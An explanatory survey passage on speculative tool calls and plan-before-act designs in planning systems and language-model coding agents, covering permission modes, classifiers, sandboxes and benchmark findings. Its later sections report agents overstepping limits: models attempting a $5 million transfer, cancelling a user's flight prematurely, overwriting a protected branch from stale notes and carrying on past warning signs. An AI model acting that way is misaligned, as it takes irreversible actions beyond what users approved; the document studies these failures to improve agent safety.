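Suppose a program looks up the representative for an address and then searches for news about that person. Each call takes 2 seconds, so the two normally take 4. If the program predicts the name correctly, it can run both calls at once and finish in 2 seconds. If the prediction is wrong, it has to restart the second call when the first one finishes, and the total is still 4 seconds. With a prediction that is right 60% of the time, the expected time is

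0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 seconds.

This assumes that predicting and checking take no time. If predicting took half a second, the total after a correct guess would be 2.5 seconds and the average would rise to 3.1. The program also makes 2.4 calls on average instead of 2, because each wrong guess wastes one.

Barish and Knoblock tested the method on RepInfo, an agent that takes a US postal address and finds news and campaign funding data for its senators and House members. RepInfo first gets the officials' names from the website Vote-Smart. It then searches Yahoo News and, in parallel, goes through three pages in turn on another site, OpenSecrets, to reach each funding chart. Finally, it combines the results.

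They added two operators to this plan. The first, Speculate, uses the address as a hint to predict the names, based on earlier runs. It can make several predictions at once, which helps with places like Marina del Rey, where one zip code covers two congressional districts. Suppose it predicts officials X and Y, and Vote-Smart returns X and Z. Speculate confirms X and sends Z through the remaining steps, so the program doesn't repeat its work on X.

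The second operator, SpecGuard, holds back results until Speculate has confirmed the predictions behind them, so the user never sees the results for Y. It goes just before the plan's output, or before any operator that could irreversibly affect the outside world. PUCCINI also acted on assumptions and checked them afterwards, but its published rules allowed a command that changed files to run before the check.

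Speculative steps run at a lower priority than ordinary ones, so they don't take processor time from work the program definitely needs. Limiting how many can run at once also limits their use of the network.

### What RepInfo gained

The table gives the results for RepInfo.

| Predictions | Time (milliseconds) | Speed-up | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | 8,770 | – | Measured |
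| All right | 2,400 | 3.65 times | Measured |
| All wrong | About 8,790 | None | Measured |
| Right half the time | 5,595 | 1.57 times | Calculated |

In the best case, the program took about as long as the slowest single page, which needed 2,380 milliseconds. It did this by using the address to predict the names and then predicting the OpenSecrets pages that depended on them. Barish and Knoblock call this cascading speculation.

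The two measured cases with speculation are extremes. For the best case, Barish and Knoblock reused an address from earlier runs, so the program had already seen every answer. For the worst case, they used a new address, and every prediction failed. The calculated average assumes that the predictions in a run are either all right or all wrong. Separately, they estimated an 86% chance of correctly predicting the federal officials from an address. Using only that prediction would reduce the average time to 7,043 milliseconds, a speed-up of about 1.25 times.

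Long chains offer the largest gains but are the hardest to predict. Barish and Knoblock calculate that speculation could cut the time for ten consecutive one-second queries from 10 seconds to 1.1 if all nine predictions were right. If each prediction were independently right 60% of the time, all nine would be right in about 1% of runs, though partial success would still save some time.

Speculation also avoids some of the problems of using stored answers. A prediction may come from an old run, but RepInfo checks it against Vote-Smart's current answer and fetches the news during the current run.

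### Speculative tool calls in language-model agents

Since 2024, researchers have applied speculative execution to agents built on language models. These agents choose a tool call, such as a web search, and wait for the result before choosing the next. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which tools took 35% to 61% of the total time. *SPORK* (2026) points out that the share of time spent waiting for tools grows as the models get faster.

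One approach is to guess which tool call the main model will make. In *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a much smaller model receives the same prompt and usually finishes first. The agent starts the tool call the small model generates. If the main model then produces the same call, the agent uses the one already under way.

In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues instead predict the response to the current call, much as Barish and Knoblock did. A fast model, the Speculator, guesses the response, and the agent uses that guess to choose its next call and start it early. When the real response arrives from the slower Actor, which may be a tool, a larger model or a person, the agent chooses its next call as usual and uses the early one only if the two match.

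Ye and colleagues measured the time saved in chess games between language models. While one player was choosing a move, the system predicted three likely moves and started working out the other player's reply to each. One of the three predictions was right in 54.7% of rounds, which reduced the time taken by an average of 19.5% over five runs. In a simulated shop, the Speculator correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the tool calls needed to answer a customer's next message. On questions that needed several Wikipedia searches, it predicted up to 46% of the calls with three guesses. For these two tasks, they report prediction accuracy but not time saved.

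Their basic method can save at most half the time, even with perfect, instant predictions. After a correct guess, the agent waits for the early call to finish before it speculates again, so it can overlap calls only in pairs. If p is the chance of a correct guess and predictions are instant, the saving over a long run approaches

p / (1 + p).

For the chess games, this would be about 35%, well above the measured 19.5%. The Speculator took time to make its guesses, and a correct guess saved little when the next move was easy. Predicting several steps ahead raises the limit to p, but the agent may then have to discard more work. *SpecHop* (2026), which speculates continuously through a series of searches, reports lower latency but noticeably more calls.

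Predicting an agent's tool calls more accurately doesn't always save much time. *AOSpec* (2026) found that a few slow calls account for most of the time spent on tools, so correctly predicting many quick ones has little effect. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) tries to improve accuracy by training the agent's own model to predict its next call, because smaller models often fail to match the agent's choices.

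### When a wrong guess leaves something behind

The 2.8-second example depends on the agent being able to discard the second call. Suppose the first call finds the name of a file the user wants to delete, and the second deletes it. If the prediction is right 60% of the time, the agent would delete the wrong file in about 40% of runs. Restarting the second call would delete the right file but not restore the wrong one.

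Even when the agent can undo a wrong action, the time this takes may cancel the benefit. In this example, speculation saves 1.2 seconds on average. If the agent spends r seconds undoing each wrong guess before it restarts, it loses an average of 0.4 × r seconds, so speculation saves time only if undoing a wrong guess takes less than 3 seconds.

Ye and colleagues allow early calls that are reversible, confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment) or idempotent, meaning that repeating the call changes nothing further. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that idempotency is the wrong test. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file even once is harmful. The paper recommends marking each tool by whether an early call could have an external effect that the agent can't recover from. Calls to tools marked unsafe must wait until the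 main model confirms them.

Song and colleagues compared this rule with two others in a simulation. The agent predicted that each user would repeat their last call to a tool, so the prediction was wrong when, for example, the user wanted to send money to a different account. The table gives averages for sequences of 400 calls.

| Rule for running a predicted call early | Wrong irreversible actions | Early calls that caused no irreversible harm |
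|---|---|---|
| Always run it | 124 | 255 |
| Run an unsafe tool only if confidence is high | 40 | 244 |
| Never run an unsafe tool early | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule, so the useful result is the number of correct early calls the rule prevented, about 41 per sequence. The confidence rule failed because an outdated call can look very similar to the current request. In tests with real model outputs, some wrong predictions had similarity scores as high as 0.9995. The safer rule still depends on someone marking every tool correctly. Song and colleagues also report a speed-up of up to 1.74 times, but this comes from generating the text of tool calls faster, not from running tools early.

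Some changes are safe enough to make on a guess because a later decision can overwrite them. Ye and colleagues tested this on a Linux setting that controls how long each program runs before another gets a turn. A fast model adjusted the setting every second, and a slower model replaced the fast model's choice every 10 to 15 seconds. During recovery from a poor setting, the 95th-percentile delay averaged 37.93 milliseconds, versus 54.00 with the slower model alone. A bad guess could still slow the computer until the next adjustment, so Ye and colleagues don't count this method as lossless.

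Another option is to run the predicted call in a copy of the agent's files. *BunshinRL* (2026), a system for training agents, copies the whole workspace and adopts the changed copy only if the agent makes the same call and the files that call depends on are still valid. Even a predicted `rm` would do no harm, because the agent could discard the copy. AOSpec also requires both the call and its starting state to match. *TomasuLLM* (2026) accepts an early read only after comparing the file's contents to check that they haven't changed.

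Discarding a copied workspace can't undo effects on the outside world, such as an email already sent. TomasuLLM therefore treats outside services and other tools with unknown effects as a barrier to speculation. Limiting the agent to read-only calls doesn't fully solve the problem. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost Tool Calls* that even a discarded query has already disclosed something about the user's intentions.

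Discarding every wrong guess also doesn't correct the agent's own decisions. Ye and colleagues call their main method lossless because its outcome should be no worse than if the same agent worked one step at a time. If that agent would delete draft.tex before searching it for the word "theorem", the speculative version can also confirm the deletion and lose the file.

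## Language-model agents: reading before approval, then acting step by step

Most agents built on language models have no planner like XII's. The model generates a command, receives the output and then generates the next command, often without writing a complete plan. Several coding agents, which edit and test software in a user's files, now have planning modes. The agent reads files and proposes a plan, but is not supposed to edit anything until the user agrees.

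### The observe-and-act loop

The usual form of this loop is ReAct, which dates from 2022. In the formal version given in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), the model receives a context, c, containing its instructions and the task, and a history

hₜ = ⟨r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ⟩,

where each r is a written thought, each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed afterwards. The model then writes the next thought and action. The surrounding program runs the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

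If a user asks such an agent to print every file in /papers, it can run `ls /papers`, see a.dvi and b.dvi, and run `lpr` on both. It interleaves for the same reason XII did, but XII kept a separate record of its open goals, causal links and unexecuted actions. A ReAct agent has only the text of its history, from which the model must infer what is left to do.

According to the survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), ReAct did substantially better than methods that only reasoned or only acted. Another early design, plan-and-execute, has the model divide the task into subtasks before it starts. A ReAct-style agent then carries out each subtask, so the system still interleaves planning and execution within each one.

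*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts ReAct with agents that follow a fixed plan. ReAct can change its next step as soon as a tool returns something unexpected, but it needs a model call for every action and is prone to "short-term thinking". An agent with a fixed plan does most of its expensive reasoning at the start and is slower to adapt.

### Planning first compared with acting step by step

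*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a whole plan with acting step by step on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving hospital patients between wards. Ten of the tasks were impossible. In the offline version, the model read a full description and wrote a complete plan. In the online version, it used tools to inspect the current state or take one action at a time, and any action with a false precondition ended the run.

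The table gives each model's best result on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Whole plan first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

An online agent could get the full description with four calls, write the same plan as the offline model and execute it within its budget, so the online rules did not cause this gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents probably did worse because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, and based those actions on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

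The comparison favours planning first, because the description contained every relevant fact, so acting could reveal nothing new. All four models are also fairly old, and none was trained to reason at length.

Results with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4, vary by task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares plain ReAct with a planning pattern called Search. The last column shows how often at least one of three ReAct runs succeeded.

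| Benchmark | ReAct | Search | Any of three ReAct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 44.0% | 91.8% | 60.0% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 45.5% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 38.4% | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5.8% | 5.7% | 7.7% |

Search doubled the success rate in the simulated house but made almost no difference to software repairs. Running plain ReAct three times could have helped more with the repairs, if there were a way to identify the successful attempt.

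Software repair may gain less from an early plan because the agent first has to find out what is wrong. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, examined 500 runs by a coding agent and found that it typically made its first edit to the project's source code 60% of the way through a run. Before that, it mostly read code, ran commands and tried to reproduce the bug. Some of this work also changed files in order to gain information, since the agent could write a scratch script to trigger the bug, much as XII runs `cd` before `ls`.

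Patel and colleagues then blocked the first source-code edit, gave the history so far to a second model, and passed that model's repair plan back to the agent. The agent solved 325 of 500 tasks, up from 251. A system that reviewed the agent's work throughout the run did about as well, solving 338, but spent nearly nine times as much on the reviewing model.

The pause itself helped little. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues resumed 223 failed runs from a point before the first edit. The agent recovered 9 without a plan, 12 with a plan from its own model, and 79 with a plan from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the benefit therefore came from a better model reading the evidence. Timing also mattered, because an earlier plan had too little evidence behind it, and a later one had to undo changes the agent had already built on.

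An agent may not follow the plan in its instructions. In one experiment in *From Plan to Action* (2026), coding agents received a plan to patch the bug before reproducing it. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from exploring the code to patching, and its success rate barely changed (38.3% with the usual order, 38% with the new one). Reminding the agents of the plan at intervals improved their success rates. A written plan only influences the model's choice of what to do next, whereas an ordering constraint in XII's plan determines what can run next.

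### What coding agents may do in a planning mode

Planning modes separate reading from editing more firmly. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, traces the idea to ReAct and to earlier coding agents such as Cline. The modes differ in how they enforce the separation.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent can read files, run shell commands to explore, and write a plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, as the page stood in November 2026, the program normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Its treatment of shell commands depends on the session:

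- If auto mode is available, a second model, called the classifier, reviews shell commands by default. The program runs those it approves and blocks the rest.
- If auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned off this use of it, commands from a built-in read-only set can run. The user has to approve any others.
- In a terminal session where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks, planning commands mostly run without review, and the program does not block edits.

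The model also receives written instructions. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, quotes a version under which the model "MUST NOT make any edits" except to the plan file. So in most sessions, both the instructions and the program restrict editing.

When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning. The user can also rewrite the plan before approving it. Approval ends plan mode, and the chosen permission mode then determines which actions need review. In auto mode, a classifier checks for risks, including actions that go beyond the request.

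OpenAI's Codex separates its planning instructions from its technical limits. A version of the instructions from early 2026, in OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, allows "non-mutating" actions that improve the plan, such as reading files and searching code. The agent may also run tests and builds that write to caches, as long as they don't edit files tracked by version control. It may not apply patches or run a formatter that rewrites files. In doubtful cases, the model has to judge whether an action counts as "doing the work" or planning it.

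These instructions also tell the model to explore before asking the user about anything it could find out that way. It should ask about preferences early, and if the user doesn't reply, it can use a recommended default and list it as an assumption. The final plan has to name the files to change and leave no decisions to whoever carries it out. Codex therefore interleaves reading with planning, but aims for a complete plan before it edits anything. If the user asks it to go ahead while it is still in plan mode, the instructions tell it to plan the work rather than do it.

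A sandbox sets the technical limits by using the operating system to restrict what commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only mode with `/permissions`. In this mode's interactive form, the agent can read files but needs approval to make edits, run commands or use the network. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes `/plan` as a separate command and doesn't mention any change to the sandbox, so a user who wants an enforced limit should probably use both `/plan` and read-only mode.

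*Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode that restricts which tools Google's agent can use. The agent can read and search files, ask the user questions, and use outside tools marked as read-only, for example to look up an issue on GitHub. It can write only its own plans. The user reviews the proposed strategy, then switches to a mode that allows editing.

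A similar mode in Continue, another coding agent, removes the terminal altogether. But Continue's *What is Plan mode?* says the agent can still use every tool connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. Some of those tools may change data, so the mode is not completely read-only.

In *Planning Mode in Practice*, Vaughan (2026) recommends planning first for ambiguous problems but considers it wasteful for single-file fixes.

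### How these agents differ from XII

Language-model agents have replaced most of XII's explicit records with text and judgement.

| Part of the process | XII | Current coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a command | Preconditions and effects, written by a programmer | A tool description, plus what the model knows about the command |
| What counts as a read | The "observe" label on each effect | The type of tool, command rules, a classifier or the agent's own model |
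| Changes while the plan is partial | Allowed, but normally only after other planning work | Mostly blocked in planning modes, otherwise allowed |
| Goals still to be met | A list of open goals | The user's request and the conversation so far |
| One step undoing another | The planner checks causal links for threats | The model or user has to notice |
| When to stop looking | Local closed world information | The model decides |
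| A command nobody has described | XII can't use it | The agent can try it |

The last row is a large advantage, because a coding agent can read the manual for an unfamiliar program and run it straight away.

The drawback is that no part of the system has a reliable description of what a command will change. Rules based on names are of limited use, because `git branch` lists a project's branches but `git branch draft` creates one. Some outside tools are labeled read-only or destructive, and Codex always asks for approval if a tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. These labels are the nearest equivalent to XII's "cause" and "observe". But a label on a whole tool doesn't identify which file the tool will change, so it can't be used to predict that deleting draft.tex would prevent a later word count.

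*Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes a fixed check that admits or refuses each of the model's actions before it runs. A refused action changes no files, so the agent can correct it and try again. A simple check of command options would wrongly reject `grep -rn -colour pat`, which looks like a misspelling but is valid. The proposed checker can admit such a command without certifying that it is correct.

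The user's approval can make up for some of the missing threat detection. If the plan reads "delete draft.tex, then count its words", most people will see the problem. If it reads "remove old drafts, then report word counts", they may not, because the conflict appears only once the agent has chosen the files. Codex's requirement for exact file paths makes such conflicts easier to spot. Approval also helps with the unreadable /archive directory, because the agent can ask before it runs `chmod`.

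### Do agents check before they change something?

In the planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never queried it, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Skipping a query was not always a mistake, because an agent could track the state from the initial description. But about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions were false. The agents also recognised few of the impossible tasks, correctly declaring a task impossible in 8.9% of attempts across both versions of the test.

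A more recent model can read many files and still skip an important check. *Soteria* (2026) describes a task in which an agent using Gemini 3 Flash had to record the best result from a set of experiments. The agent made two tool calls, one to fetch the experiments and one to write the output file. It did not list the workspace or read the template already there, so it could not know whether it was overwriting something. The same agent made 685 reads and 281 writes overall, but broke at least one rule about such checks in 21 of 43 tasks. Some of these lapses were probably harmless, because one of the rules required the agent to read every file again after writing it.

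The broadest test, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either refuse the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing value in the request or conflicting evidence in a file. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

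Of 17 models, the best scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of the tasks they should not. Scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4% on pairs with missing information and from 6.7% to 53.3% on pairs with high-stakes actions. The models were current in the first half of 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

On the versions they should have declined, the models refused or asked for clarification about as often when the task involved changes (63.0% of responses) as when it involved only reading and reporting (62.0%). Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

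In one case that closely resembles the premature actions in BUMP, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with no flight. They could have avoided this by reading the whole request and checking for seats before cancelling. IPEM could have made the same mistake if it had deferred the rebooking.

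More reading would not fix all of these failures. Among tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, in 74% of the failures the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output and carried on. In XII, a new fact that made a precondition false would have stopped the step that needed it, whereas a language model has to recognise that the fact matters.

An agent may also rely on an old fact when it could easily check the current one. *StateWise* (2026) illustrates this with a coding agent whose stored notes list a branch as unprotected. The branch has since become protected, but the agent acts on its notes and tries to overwrite the branch's history. The remedy in *StateWise* is to verify the facts an action depends on just before running it, then correct the notes so that later tasks don't repeat the mistake.

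Sometimes an agent should avoid reading. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in 60 artificial worlds where an agent could read records and then travel back in time once. Anything it had read stayed true, so reading the wrong record could lock in the fact it needed to change. Four of the five models tested, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, read such a record in between a quarter and three quarters of episodes. A reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them, though neither helped the oldest model. Reading can cause the same kind of problem on real systems, for example when `grep` resets the access times of log files.

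Passing a test once is weak evidence that an agent is safe. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that damage varied from run to run and that no tested combination caused it every time. If an agent does damage in 10% of runs on a task, one trial has a 90% chance of missing it, and three trials have a 73% chance. The paper therefore argues for a check in every run, just before the agent commits a change.

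### Snapshots, transactions and undo

If an agent can't reliably tell which actions are premature, the next best protection is to make its actions reversible. Codex follows this principle when it starts. It recommends letting the agent edit files without asking each time if the folder is under version control, and read-only mode if it isn't. OpenAI also advises users to commit their work often so that they can roll back in small steps.

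A commit saves a snapshot of files at one moment. If the user commits a project at noon and the agent deletes draft.tex at 12:10, the user can restore the file from the noon commit but loses anything written in between. Git, the usual version-control system, saves only the files it has been told to track, so if draft.tex was a new file that nobody had added, the commit contains no copy of it.

If the user edited notes.tex while the agent was working, restoring the full snapshot from noon would remove those edits along with the agent's. Restoring only the files the agent changed is safer, but it requires a record of which files those were.

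A transaction, most common in databases, groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. An agent asked to delete three duplicate customer records could start a transaction, run the deletion and check how many rows it affected. If it affected 3,000, the agent can roll back and the records stay. The agent can therefore see the result of a change before committing to it, which `rm` does not allow. After the commit, the agent can no longer roll back and needs a backup to restore the records.

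These methods work only on systems that hold the old state, so they can't retrieve an email from someone else's inbox. The same limit affects testing. *PreAct* (2026) describes an agent that turns a successful run into a reusable program, but before saving it, the agent resets the environment and runs the program to check it. If the task sends a message or charges a card, the check would do so again.

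Some of these actions can be partly remedied. A shop can refund a payment, but the customer may already have gone overdrawn, and a correction to a mistaken email doesn't remove the original. An agent can avoid the problem by preparing the step without completing it, for example by saving the email as a draft for the user to send.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to build in such precautions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that none of the benchmarks it discusses for this kind of action scores whether the agent recorded a way to undo it. A payment or deletion counts as correct if it completes the task, even if it relied on information that later turns out to be outdated.
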